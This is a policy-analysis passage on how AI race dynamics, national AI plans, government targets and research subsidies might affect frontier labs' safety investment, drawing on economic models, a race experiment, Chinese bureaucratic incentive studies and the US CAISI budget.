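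This cooperation is fragile. If safety is already far behind, the leading firm may race forever because it would lose too much by waiting. Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain. When firms can hide new models until release, one can build a lead before its rival notices. In much of the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if this delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten it. In their model, firms choose how fast to move but not how much to spend on safety.

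Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do model that choice. In their model, firms shift resources from safety to speed as the number of competitors grows. Beyond a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the Harris School of Public Policy's account, Dziuda explains that a firm outside the race would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well race and hope to win.

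National plans can add racers, for instance by funding a domestic lab because the leading ones are foreign. In Gan's model, where each lab brings its own compute, going from two labs to three raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, and a fourth raises it to 81%. But Polborn (2025) found in a different model that additional players make everyone less reckless. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of recklessness can last, so a plan that raised the prize for an already cautious lab might change nothing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, also find that the type of entrant matters. A publicly supported project that put safety ahead of speed could make the race safer and encourage private firms to be more careful.

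The models differ on what one careful lab can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a firm's rivals to slow down if it can convincingly commit to slowing down itself. In Gan's main scenario, when one lab almost stops its capability research, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% of compute, but the industry achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. Labs could therefore sincerely ask governments for binding rules while racing as hard as before.

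### Paired players in an online race

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Their average age was about 28, and 44% of those analysed were South African. Each played a company in a technology race against one other participant and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round.

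Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did:

| Player's earnings in the round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winner or tied player then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum faced a 30% risk.

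Only this maximum differed between groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group later, when a revised model suggested that a difference would appear there.

| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices from round two |
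|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The 10% group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The 60% and 90% groups differed by less than a thirtieth of a standard deviation.

The payoffs help explain why higher risk did so little. In a nine-round race where both players always choose Safe, each earns 59 units. A player who switches to Unsafe once wins the whole prize, and even under the 90% maximum the risk of losing it is only 10%, so the expected payoff rises to about 99. If both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7 units under the 90% maximum. Under the 10% maximum each can expect 61, slightly more than if both always play Safe, so players in that group had little reason to cooperate on safety.

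After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 individual choices and found most clearly that players copied their rivals. In a simple regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. When the effect could vary with the player's own last move and position, the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe. In the pre-registered regression, which allows some pairs to be more inclined towards Unsafe than others, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, narrowly short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

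The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and 27% higher odds in another (p = 0.11). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect is reversed, and those ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. Players often get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the effects of position and habit are hard to separate. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating any of these patterns as causal.

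They nevertheless conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. That may be right, but their experiment did not test it. Every player had a rival and the prize was always 100 units, so the results can't show what would happen without competition or with a larger prize. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the danger in Gan's model affects every lab.

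The finding most relevant to firms is probably that players copied their rivals' risk-taking. If people playing for a few pounds respond to a rival's last risky move, a lab's managers might respond similarly when a competitor shortens its testing. But the players could see each other's choices and risk after every round, which labs usually can't, and they had no customers, regulators, safety staff or reputation to consider. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which cites the experiment, makes the general point that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change how competition affects safety. The size of the effects among paired players therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much a lab would cut from its safety budget.

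### From a larger prize to a national plan

Several recent works treat competition between states as a threat to safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, note that governments see AI as economically and strategically important. A government may therefore have to choose between safety measures and capability if other countries do not adopt the same measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further and argues that a race in which every side puts enormous value on being first would probably divert time and resources from safety research. This crowding-out claim is based on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements of any lab's spending.

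One state's plan may also provoke another's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which could raise the stakes for labs on both sides. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models competition between the United States and China. Gan models competition between labs. Fudenberg and Koh model competition between firms, although they think their results might extend to rivalry between the two countries. None of these models connects competition between countries to competition between labs or firms, so none shows how much a government's desire to win affects a lab's investment in safety.

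Contrary to the usual worry, a national AI plan could also slow the race. In Gan's model, the labs' speed depends on how much more the winner gets than everyone else. A plan that doubled both the prize and each lab's ordinary business would leave that speed unchanged. A plan that doubled only the ordinary business would shrink the prize from a half to a third of what the labs stand to gain. Gan does not report this case, but the model's equations imply that capability research would fall from 50% of compute to between 11% and 25%, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to between 53% and 66%.

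Adoption targets seem to create more ordinary business rather than a larger prize for winning the race. A European firm that uses the third-best model counts towards the EU's 75% target as much as one that uses the best. Much of the American plan removes rules for all labs, whether they are ahead or behind. A large exclusive contract, or a promise to protect a single national champion, would increase the prize for winning. A plan's adoption targets could therefore ease the race a little while its talk of winning, or the contracts that follow from it, made the race worse.

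The prize for winning the race may also be so large already that a national plan adds little to it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests treating leading developers as rational actors who believe that winning the race to AGI amounts to deciding humanity's fate. In Gan's model, four competing labs already put all the compute they can into capability research, and a larger prize would not change that.

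Stronger competition also need not reduce every kind of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, though it warns that the short-term fight for market share can interfere. This fits Tsoy's model, in which customers pay for products with fewer everyday failures. The models of catastrophic risk leave out such customers, so they may overstate how much racing reduces safety spending in the broad sense. This omission gives little reason to dismiss the concern about racing's effect on alignment research.

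The race may also shape the plans. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent who works in AI governance wrote that race dynamics contribute directly to more lobbying for deregulation. A plan that removes rules could therefore be a result of the same pressure that makes labs hurry.

If a plan enlarged the prize, the leading lab's valuation should rise relative to those of its closest rivals once investors learned of the plan. None of these works tests for such a change, which would be difficult to detect because valuations also move with new models and new revenue.

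## What state targets and research subsidies did in other fields

Governments have set targets and paid for research in other fields for decades, and economists have measured the response. Unlike research on national AI plans, these studies have a comparison group. For example, they can compare cities under a strict pollution target with cities under a looser one, or the same company before and after a grant. None of them concerns AI, so it is hard to judge how far their findings apply to it.

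### One measured task and one unmeasured task

Much of this research builds on the model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) of how to pay someone with several duties when the employer can measure only some of the results. The paper's first example is teaching. Standardised tests measure basic skills but don't measure curiosity, creative thinking or much of a pupil's ability to write and speak, so paying teachers for test scores gives them a reason to spend less time on those things. Critics of such schemes argued that a fixed salary would be better, and some versions of the model support that conclusion.

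A lab could face a similar choice. Suppose a government rewards it for deployment, and a team divides its week between helping customers adopt a model and testing the model for dangerous behaviour. Outsiders can count the new customers but can't judge the testing. Without a reward, the team willingly works 40 hours and splits them evenly. The numbers in the table are invented but follow the logic of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Each cell gives the hours of deployment work, then the hours of safety testing.

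| Reward per hour of deployment work | Hours fully interchangeable | Tasks partly compete | Each task makes the other easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
| 6 | 46 and 0 | 28 and 16 | 28 and 24 |
| 15 | 55 and 0 | 40 and 10 | 40 and 30 |

If the hours are fully interchangeable, even a tiny reward ends the testing, because an hour of deployment work is no more tiring and pays better. If the tasks only partly compete, testing declines gradually. At a reward of 15, the team works ten more hours than before but does half as much testing. In the last column, the reward increases testing too, which could happen if engineers who help customers keep finding faults, making the testers' job easier.

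The same numbers show how large a reward the government should want to pay. Say it values an hour of deployment at 10 and an hour of testing at *v*. When the tasks partly compete, and leaving aside the team's dislike of uncertain pay, the best reward is

10 − 0.5*v*,

where 0.5 is how strongly the tasks compete in this example. The best reward is 5 if testing is worth as much as deployment, and zero if testing is worth twice as much. Above that, the government should in principle penalise deployment. When each task makes the other easier, the minus sign becomes a plus and the best reward is larger than 10.

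Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider remedies other than changing the reward. An employer can split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one worker on performance pay and the rest to another on something closer to a fixed wage. A lab with a separate safety team on fixed salaries has done this, but the managers who set that team's budget and share of compute are still rewarded for deployment. An employer can also restrict the competing activity by rule, such as a ban on releasing a model before certain tests.

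Some patterns in business fit the model. Electronics firms tend to employ their own salespeople, instead of using outside agents on commission, where individual sales are hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees pay royalties of at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. These patterns are evidence of how employers write contracts, not of how much unmeasured work people drop once someone starts paying for measured work. Studies of Chinese officials come closer to measuring that effect.

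### Chinese officials under ceilings and quotas

Local leaders in China depend for promotion on superiors who judge them partly by numbers. In 2004 the central government began giving each province ceilings for several categories of accidental death. Officials could be denied promotion if their province exceeded a ceiling. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings.

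Accidents are partly a matter of luck, so a province with a ceiling of 1,000 deaths should end the year at 1,005 about as often as at 995. In every category, Fisman and Wang found many reports just below the ceiling and few just above it. Officials can't control the number of deaths that finely by making roads and mines safer, so the most likely explanation is that some of them adjusted the figures.

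Deaths also fell more in provinces that had adopted safety incentives for their own officials. Because these are reported deaths, the fall could reflect fewer accidents or better concealment. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advises anyone who designs such incentives to expect inspectors both to improve safety and to manipulate the measure of their performance.

Pollution targets show the trade-off with growth more directly. In late 2005, China's central government began judging the mayors and party secretaries of prefecture-level cities mainly on cuts in sulphur dioxide. Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, compared changes in cities more and less affected by the new priority. Emissions and GDP growth both fell significantly. Officials in the cities with stricter goals were willing to give up growth to meet them.

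Officials shifted effort from growth to a protective goal once the government could measure it and had put it first, which is the reverse of what critics of AI plans fear. Making the goal a priority probably mattered as much as measuring it. Officials had long known that sulphur dioxide was harmful, but they would have had much less reason to slow their own economies if the target had been one figure in a long list of indicators.

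A minimum standard has a different weakness, which is that performance can slip once officials are sure to meet it. *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* (Cao, Weng and colleagues, 2023) studied officials who had to meet a minimum for air quality while strong incentives pushed them towards growth. It used daily data for each city to compare air quality before and after the city's target was safely met or clearly lost. The air became significantly worse once a city was sure to meet its target. It tended to improve once a city was sure to miss, though less so in cities under heavier pressure to grow. The deterioration is easier to explain, since officials gained nothing more from cleaner air but were still rewarded for growth. Perhaps the air improved in the other cities because officials who were going to fail wanted to fail by a smaller margin.

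Bad figures can also mislead the government about whom to reward. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016) studied mayors who enforced China's One Child Policy. Mayors who reported better results were more likely to be promoted, but better performance on a measure they couldn't manipulate did not predict promotion. The researchers suggest that the government wanted to promote on merit but underestimated how hard it was to verify the reports. A ministry that chose AI suppliers by their own accounts of their safety work could likewise end up favouring the labs that write the best reports.

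### Whether public money adds to private research

National AI plans set targets and fund research. The effect of this funding on private research spending is hard to measure because governments choose whom to support. A subsidy to a struggling industry can look harmful because private research there may already have been falling, while a subsidy to a thriving one will look more effective than it is.

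Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, avoid this problem by using defence research, whose budget changes with wars, elections and terrorist attacks. After the attacks of September 11, the US defence research budget rose from 0.45% of GDP in 2001 to 0.60% in 2004. Some industries, such as aerospace, always receive much more of this money than others, such as textiles. Moretti and colleagues therefore predicted each industry's defence funding from the national defence research budget and how France and the United States usually divide theirs among industries. They then used only the part of government funding that this prediction explains, which should have little to do with an industry's own prospects.

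They applied the method to two sets of data:

| | Industries in OECD countries | French firms |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 26 industries in 26 countries, 1987–2009 | About 12,500 firms, 1980–2015 |
| Effect of 10% more public money on private research a year later | 5.2% more | 1.2% more |
| Approximate 95% range | 1.2% to 9.2% | −0.2% to 2.5% |
| Extra private research per unit of public money, at average values | $6 per $1 | €0.85 per €1 |

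Both estimates point to crowding in, although the French one narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Moretti and colleagues suggest that public money may pay for laboratories or training that a firm then uses for its own projects, or may relieve a shortage of credit. It may also produce knowledge that other firms in the industry build on, which would help explain why the effect is larger for whole industries than for single firms. A lab that can raise billions from investors is unlikely to be short of credit. The explanation based on shared facilities is more plausible, since a lab might take on safety projects of its own once the state had paid for a secure testing facility.

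The $6 figure depends heavily on the ratio of private to public research, because it is the percentage effect multiplied by that ratio, which averages about 12 to 1 in these data. In American aerospace in 2002, the ratio was only about 1.2 to 1, so the same percentage effect implies just 64 cents of private research for each public dollar. In an industry with a ratio of 500 to 1, it would imply about $260, which is implausible. Frontier AI is much closer to that extreme than to aerospace, so the OECD average is no guide to what a public dollar would do there. The results also cover research of every kind, so they don't show that public money would increase safety work.

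More public research in one country also generally went with more private research in the same industry in other countries close to it in geography, technology or income. This makes foreign labs a problematic comparison group, because a large American programme could change what European labs do as well.

Moretti and colleagues describe the wider literature on public research money as mixed and point to a meta-analysis of research subsidy evaluations by Dimos and Pugh (2016). After correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, Dimos and Pugh rejected the idea that subsidies displace private spending on average, but they found no substantial extra private spending either. That is a smaller effect than $6 for every dollar, and it is probably the better starting point for a subsidy about which nothing else is known.

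Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined the major postwar changes in the research budgets of five American federal agencies. Increases outside defence led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity, so at least some of the money must have paid for real research. The implied returns on these increases were 140% to 210%.

### When the money goes into salaries

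Most research spending goes to pay, and training a new scientist takes years. Using American survey data on wages, Goolsbee (1998) found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that pay rose significantly when federal research spending rose, especially for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others whose work was related to defence. Studies that measure research in dollars count those raises as extra research. Goolsbee calculates that conventional estimates of research policy's effects may therefore be 30% to 50% too high.

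*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a Forbes ASAP column on the study, adds that the data run from 1968 to 1994. Mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. The column says most of the federal money went into higher salaries, but Goolsbee's own summary says only that a significant fraction did.

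Higher pay also crowds out research at firms that receive no subsidy. In Goolsbee's example, a computer manufacturer has to pay its electrical engineers more because the government is funding their colleagues elsewhere, so it can afford less research.

How much research a subsidy buys depends on how many people enter the field when pay rises. Suppose 100 people are qualified to do a certain kind of safety research, and each earns $500,000. A government then adds $10 million to the $50 million their employers already pay them.

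| Response to a 1% rise in pay | Researchers | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the field | 100 | $600,000 |
| 1% more researchers | 110 | $548,000 |
| 3% more researchers | 115 | $523,000 |

Spending rises by 20% in every row. The amount of research rises by 0%, 10% or 15%, assuming that new researchers are as good as existing ones.

Moretti and colleagues reach a more hopeful result. In simple correlations, the number of research workers rose much more than their pay when public funding increased, but most of the corresponding causal estimates are too imprecise to confirm or rule this out. The two studies may also be compatible, because one industry can recruit researchers from another industry or from abroad, while a whole profession has no similar pool to draw on. The effect of public funding on AI safety research therefore depends heavily on whether other machine-learning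 researchers can do the work after a few months of retraining.

### Office costs that became research

A firm can also report more research without hiring anyone or raising pay. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied InnoCom, a programme that cuts the profit tax of certified high-tech firms to 15%. The standard rate was 25% after a 2008 reform. To qualify, a firm must meet requirements about its products and staff and spend a minimum share of its sales on research: 6% if sales are below 50 million yuan, 4% if they are up to 200 million, and 3% if they are higher.

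This kind of threshold creates an unusually strong incentive because the lower rate applies to the firm's whole profit. A hypothetical firm with sales of 300 million yuan, a profit of 30 million and research spending of 7 million would have to raise that spending to 9 million to get the lower rate on all 30 million of profit.

| What the firm does | Profit before tax, million yuan | Tax rate | Profit after tax, million yuan |
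|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 25% | 22.5 |
| Spends 2 million more on research | 28 | 15% | 23.8 |
| Reports 2 million of office costs as research | 30 | 15% | 25.5 |

The extra research pays for itself even if it discovers nothing. Relabelling pays better still, provided that nobody notices.

Chen, Liu and colleagues examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Many firms reported research spending at or just above the threshold for their own size group, but they did not cluster at the thresholds for other groups. Before the reform, large foreign-owned firms already had low tax rates and did not cluster. After they lost those rates, they began to cluster at 3%, like other large firms.

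Chen, Liu and colleagues used firms well away from each threshold to estimate how much research the firms near it would have reported without the tax cut. They estimated that in 2011 the tax cut raised reported research by 25% among large firms in the affected range, 17% among medium-sized firms and 10% among small ones. The estimate for medium-sized firms is fairly uncertain.

Chinese accounting rules place research under administrative expenses, alongside items such as office equipment and business travel. Other administrative expenses fell suddenly at the threshold, as they would if firms were relabelling them as research. Among large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research a firm needed to qualify. Chen, Liu and colleagues caution that the drop alone doesn't establish cause, because firms choose whether to take part. Some firms may also have moved real resources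 into research, or begun to count research they had previously overlooked. Using a fuller model of firms' choices, the researchers estimate that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled.

So roughly three quarters of it was real, and in the same model, doubling real research raises a firm's productivity by 9%. The amount of relabelling also depends on the programme's design. InnoCom requires firms to apply and go through a special audit, so inspectors can concentrate on relatively few companies. An ordinary tax credit open to every firm would spread inspectors more thinly and make relabelling easier. A larger tax cut or a lower threshold would also draw in more firms with strong reasons to relabel.

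### Three predictions for AI

If the same forces operate in AI, they should have these effects:

1. When a government rewards deployment and can't measure safety work, labs will do less of the safety work that competes with deployment for people and compute.
2. When a government rewards a safety number, labs will do some additional safety work and also improve the number in ways that make nobody safer.
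3. When qualified people are scarce, money for safety research will raise their pay more than it raises the amount of research.

The prediction about deployment relies most on the comparison with officials, but labs differ from officials in important ways. A mayor who misses a target may lose a promotion, but no one at a lab loses a job because too few European firms use AI, and China's AI indicators are merely "expected". A planning target affects a lab only through contracts, subsidies or easier credit, and it adds to a commercial incentive to deploy that already exists. A lab that does alignment research despite that incentive must have other reasons, such as its staff's convictions or a fear of regulation, so a somewhat stronger incentive may not change its research much.

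Holmstrom and Milgrom distinguish employees, who look after someone else's assets, from independent contractors, who look after their own. Chinese officials resemble the employees. Labs are closer to the contractors, because a lab that loses its customers' trust after an accident bears much of the loss itself. The case for crowding out is therefore weaker for security and monitoring than for alignment and dangerous-capability research, whose benefits go mostly to outsiders.

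An official's time is fixed, but a lab whose sales grow can expand both safety research and deployment, as long as money is what limits them. It can't quickly get more of the most experienced researchers, or more chips during a shortage, so any loss to safety research should appear in senior staff and compute before it appears in the budget. If this prediction is right, a lab that wins a large government contract should move more senior staff and compute from safety research to deployment than similar labs that didn't win one. If both kinds of work grew at the same rate, that would be evidence against the prediction.

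Gaming of targets is probably a greater danger in AI than it was in China's accident and pollution programmes, because safety outcomes are harder to measure. Deaths usually leave records and instruments can detect sulphur dioxide, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety team prevented. A lab that took terrible risks might report zero disasters every year until one happened, so yearly ceilings like China's would be useless. A government would have to count something else, such as spending, staff or the number of tests passed.

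InnoCom measured research by spending. About a quarter of the reported research spending was other spending relabelled as research, despite audits and a long-established accounting category for research. AI safety has no such category, so the relabelled share could easily be higher. If a subsidy counted safety tests instead, a lab could choose easy ones or train its model to pass them. A minimum could also lead labs already above it to do less. If a subsidy required labs to spend 5% of their budget on safety, a lab at 8% might let its share drift down, much as Chinese cities let their air get worse once they were sure to meet their targets.

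A safety metric could still be useful. Emissions fell when officials' careers depended on them, and most of the research reported under InnoCom was real. There are also few frontier labs, so a government could audit each one far more closely than China could audit thousands of manufacturers. A safety metric would help most if it carried as much weight as the growth figures alongside it, as sulphur dioxide did after 2005, and if the labs didn't produce it themselves.

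The prediction about salaries is the hardest to judge, because no one appears to have estimated how the supply of AI safety researchers responds to pay. The engineers Goolsbee studied needed years of specialised training, but a capable machine-learning researcher may be able to move into safety much faster. Each one who leaves capability research for safety also slows the work that creates the danger. If AI systems can do part of the safety research themselves, spending on compute could increase it without anyone new entering the field.

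Subsidies for AI research in general could do more harm than subsidies for safety, because if they raise pay for all machine-learning researchers, safety teams become more expensive too, including those at universities and charities that receive none of the money. Goolsbee expects higher pay to attract more people into science eventually, but the Forbes ASAP column reports that he considers this a very roundabout way to get them. Paying for training places would be more direct. To find out whether its safety money had paid for more research or just higher salaries, a government would need to know how many people did the work and what they earned, as well as how much the labs spent.

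## Public money for AI safety in the United States

The American government spends its AI safety money mainly on its own testing staff and on university research. Frontier labs receive little or none of it directly, so any effect on how much they invest in safety is indirect. For example, a government tester might show a lab a danger it had missed, or do work the lab would otherwise have paid for. The possible size of this effect depends on funding from Congress, which has provided much less than agencies would need to carry out the safety recommendations in the July 2025 AI Action Plan.

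### Safety in the Action Plan

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for most of the plan's safety work. It is a small federal testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick refocused it on national security and foreign competitors. Under the plan, CAISI leads the testing of frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and examines Chinese models for hidden weaknesses. It also helps other agencies run their own evaluations.

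A separate part of the plan covers research closer to alignment, on interpretability (how a model works inside), control (preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and robustness (resistance to tricks and attacks). The White House recommends a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). It also recommends hackathons in which academics look for flaws in AI systems. On biosecurity, it wants institutions with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, and those suppliers to share information about suspicious orders.

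The plan included no funding for any of this. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that the plan lists actions agencies "should" take, which have no legal force.

The Wilson Center doesn't count safety and growth separately in its tally of the plan's actions, but its descriptions allow a rough comparison:

| Aim | Recommended action | Public progress by August 27, 2026 |
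|---|---|---|
| Safety | Evaluate frontier models | Three published evaluations, but no record of how agencies use them |
| Safety | Enforce DNA screening | Screening rules from 2024 still apply, with no new enforcement |
| Safety | Help DNA suppliers share warnings | No sign of a new mechanism |
| Safety | Set security standards for AI data centres | An initial draft |
| Growth | Widen researchers' access to compute | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students supported |
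| Growth | Create a financial market for compute | No federal market |
| Growth | Build data centres on federal land | Sites selected, none completed |
| Growth | Export American AI | 78 applications, no priority package named |

Safety hasn't clearly fallen behind on this measure. Both sides have produced more documents than finished projects, which matches the audit's overall pattern. The DARPA programme's progress is harder to assess because the Wilson Center's account doesn't mention it. It may be among the 33 actions whose progress the audit couldn't verify. A tally of actions also counts a draft standard the same as a multibillion-dollar grant programme, so it can't show where the money went.

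### CAISI's budget

Different accounts put CAISI's budget for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on September 30, at $10 million or $15 million, and some also cite a figure of $55 million. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things.

According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress used an explanatory statement accompanying the 2026 spending law to direct "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million to expanding NIST's AI efforts through CAISI. NIST could therefore follow the statement while giving CAISI less than $10 million. But NIST can't treat these amounts as suggestions, because the law gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as one from a House–Senate conference committee (Congressional Record, 2026).

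In a letter to Congress that 25 other organisations signed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) describes CAISI's $10 million as part of the $55 million for NIST's AI efforts. This is the natural reading, since CAISI is one of those efforts. Adding the two figures would count CAISI's money twice.

IFP estimates that CAISI had $15 million available in 2026: the $10 million appropriation plus about half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which was spread over 2025 and 2026. The loan predates the Action Plan and had a somewhat narrower purpose, but IFP counts it because it pays for similar work, including tests of models and their safeguards. The loan isn't part of CAISI's regular appropriation, so Congress would have to provide about $5 million more to keep the centre at its 2026 level.

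| Fiscal year | Amount | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $5 million | Share of the modernisation loan |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriation |
| 2026 | About $15 million | Appropriation plus the rest of the loan |
| 2027 | $27 million | President's request |
| 2027 | Up to $15 million | House committee's recommendation |
| 2027–2032 | $20 million a year | Authorisation in a House bill |

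The president's request for 2027 consists of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommends at most $15 million, which matches IFP's figure for 2026 only by coincidence. CAISI's parent agency must use an unspecified part of that money for new grants on the security of AI chips and on ways to verify a chip's location. If the grants took a third of the money, CAISI would be back to $10 million for everything else.

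The $20 million a year for CAISI comes from a bill that would establish the centre in law. The bill would only authorise the funding, and Congress would have to appropriate it separately before CAISI could spend it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed.

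CAISI's final budget for 2027 is undecided. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate's bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, has no separate figure for the centre. The government is running on stopgap funding until December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

NIST could top up CAISI's budget from its main research account, about 70% of which IFP describes as flexible. But that account has less money to spare than its total suggests. It grew by $392 million in 2026, while the part for NIST's own laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to NIST's budget slides (2026). The growth came from $405.3 million for local projects chosen by members of Congress. For 2027, the House bill would cut the research money outside such projects by another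 $119 million, to $725 million, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The bill would therefore raise CAISI's maximum while cutting the budget NIST might use to supplement it.

### What $84 million would buy

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Action Plan and Lutnick's announcement assign to it. Four areas of work account for $52 million:

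- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to run evaluations and follow developments in AI
- $10.2 million to share findings, work on international standards and coordinate with industry
- $3.5 million to bring expertise into government

The other $32 million covers compute, contractors, overhead and support staff.

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Using IFP's percentages for other costs, a budget of $84 million would pay for about 185 employees. With the same proportions, CAISI's 2026 budget of $15 million would pay for about 33, less than a fifth of the staff it needs.

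A smaller version of CAISI would cost $26 million, close to the president's request. IFP expects this version could test new models for the most serious risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It could not join DARPA's work on interpretability, control and robustness. A partial budget increase would therefore pay for dangerous-capability testing first and leave out CAISI's share of the research closest to alignment.

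IFP based its estimate on conversations with evaluation organisations and on staffing at similar bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. IFP signed the ARI letter asking Congress for more money, so it isn't a neutral source. Still, the pay it assumes looks modest for people frontier labs also want to hire, and IFP says that senior researchers would have to earn more than the normal federal pay ceiling.

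IFP's comparison with Britain is less helpful. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. But testing a model costs about the same in either country, and a larger government budget doesn't mean there are more frontier models to test.

### Limits on publishing

A larger budget would not guarantee that anyone outside government saw the results. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with the companies that make the models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) then described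 reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models.

In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and publish its findings "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and proposed that it and CAISI work together. In August, a House member introduced a bill on NIST's authority to carry out certain assessments and on the terms of AI agreements (OurCongress, *H.R. 10180*, 2026). It went to the same committee that had approved Obernolte's bill.

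It is unclear how quickly the publishing limits took effect. In August, the Wilson Center still described CAISI as an active publisher and cited its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. However, the DeepSeek evaluation dates from May 1, before the reported order. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

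The White House has taken more control of the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI. The same Associated Press story, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), describes CAISI staff reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

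The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration still withheld key documents after a lawsuit over access to government records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what labs are expected to do under the framework or whether any lab has done it.

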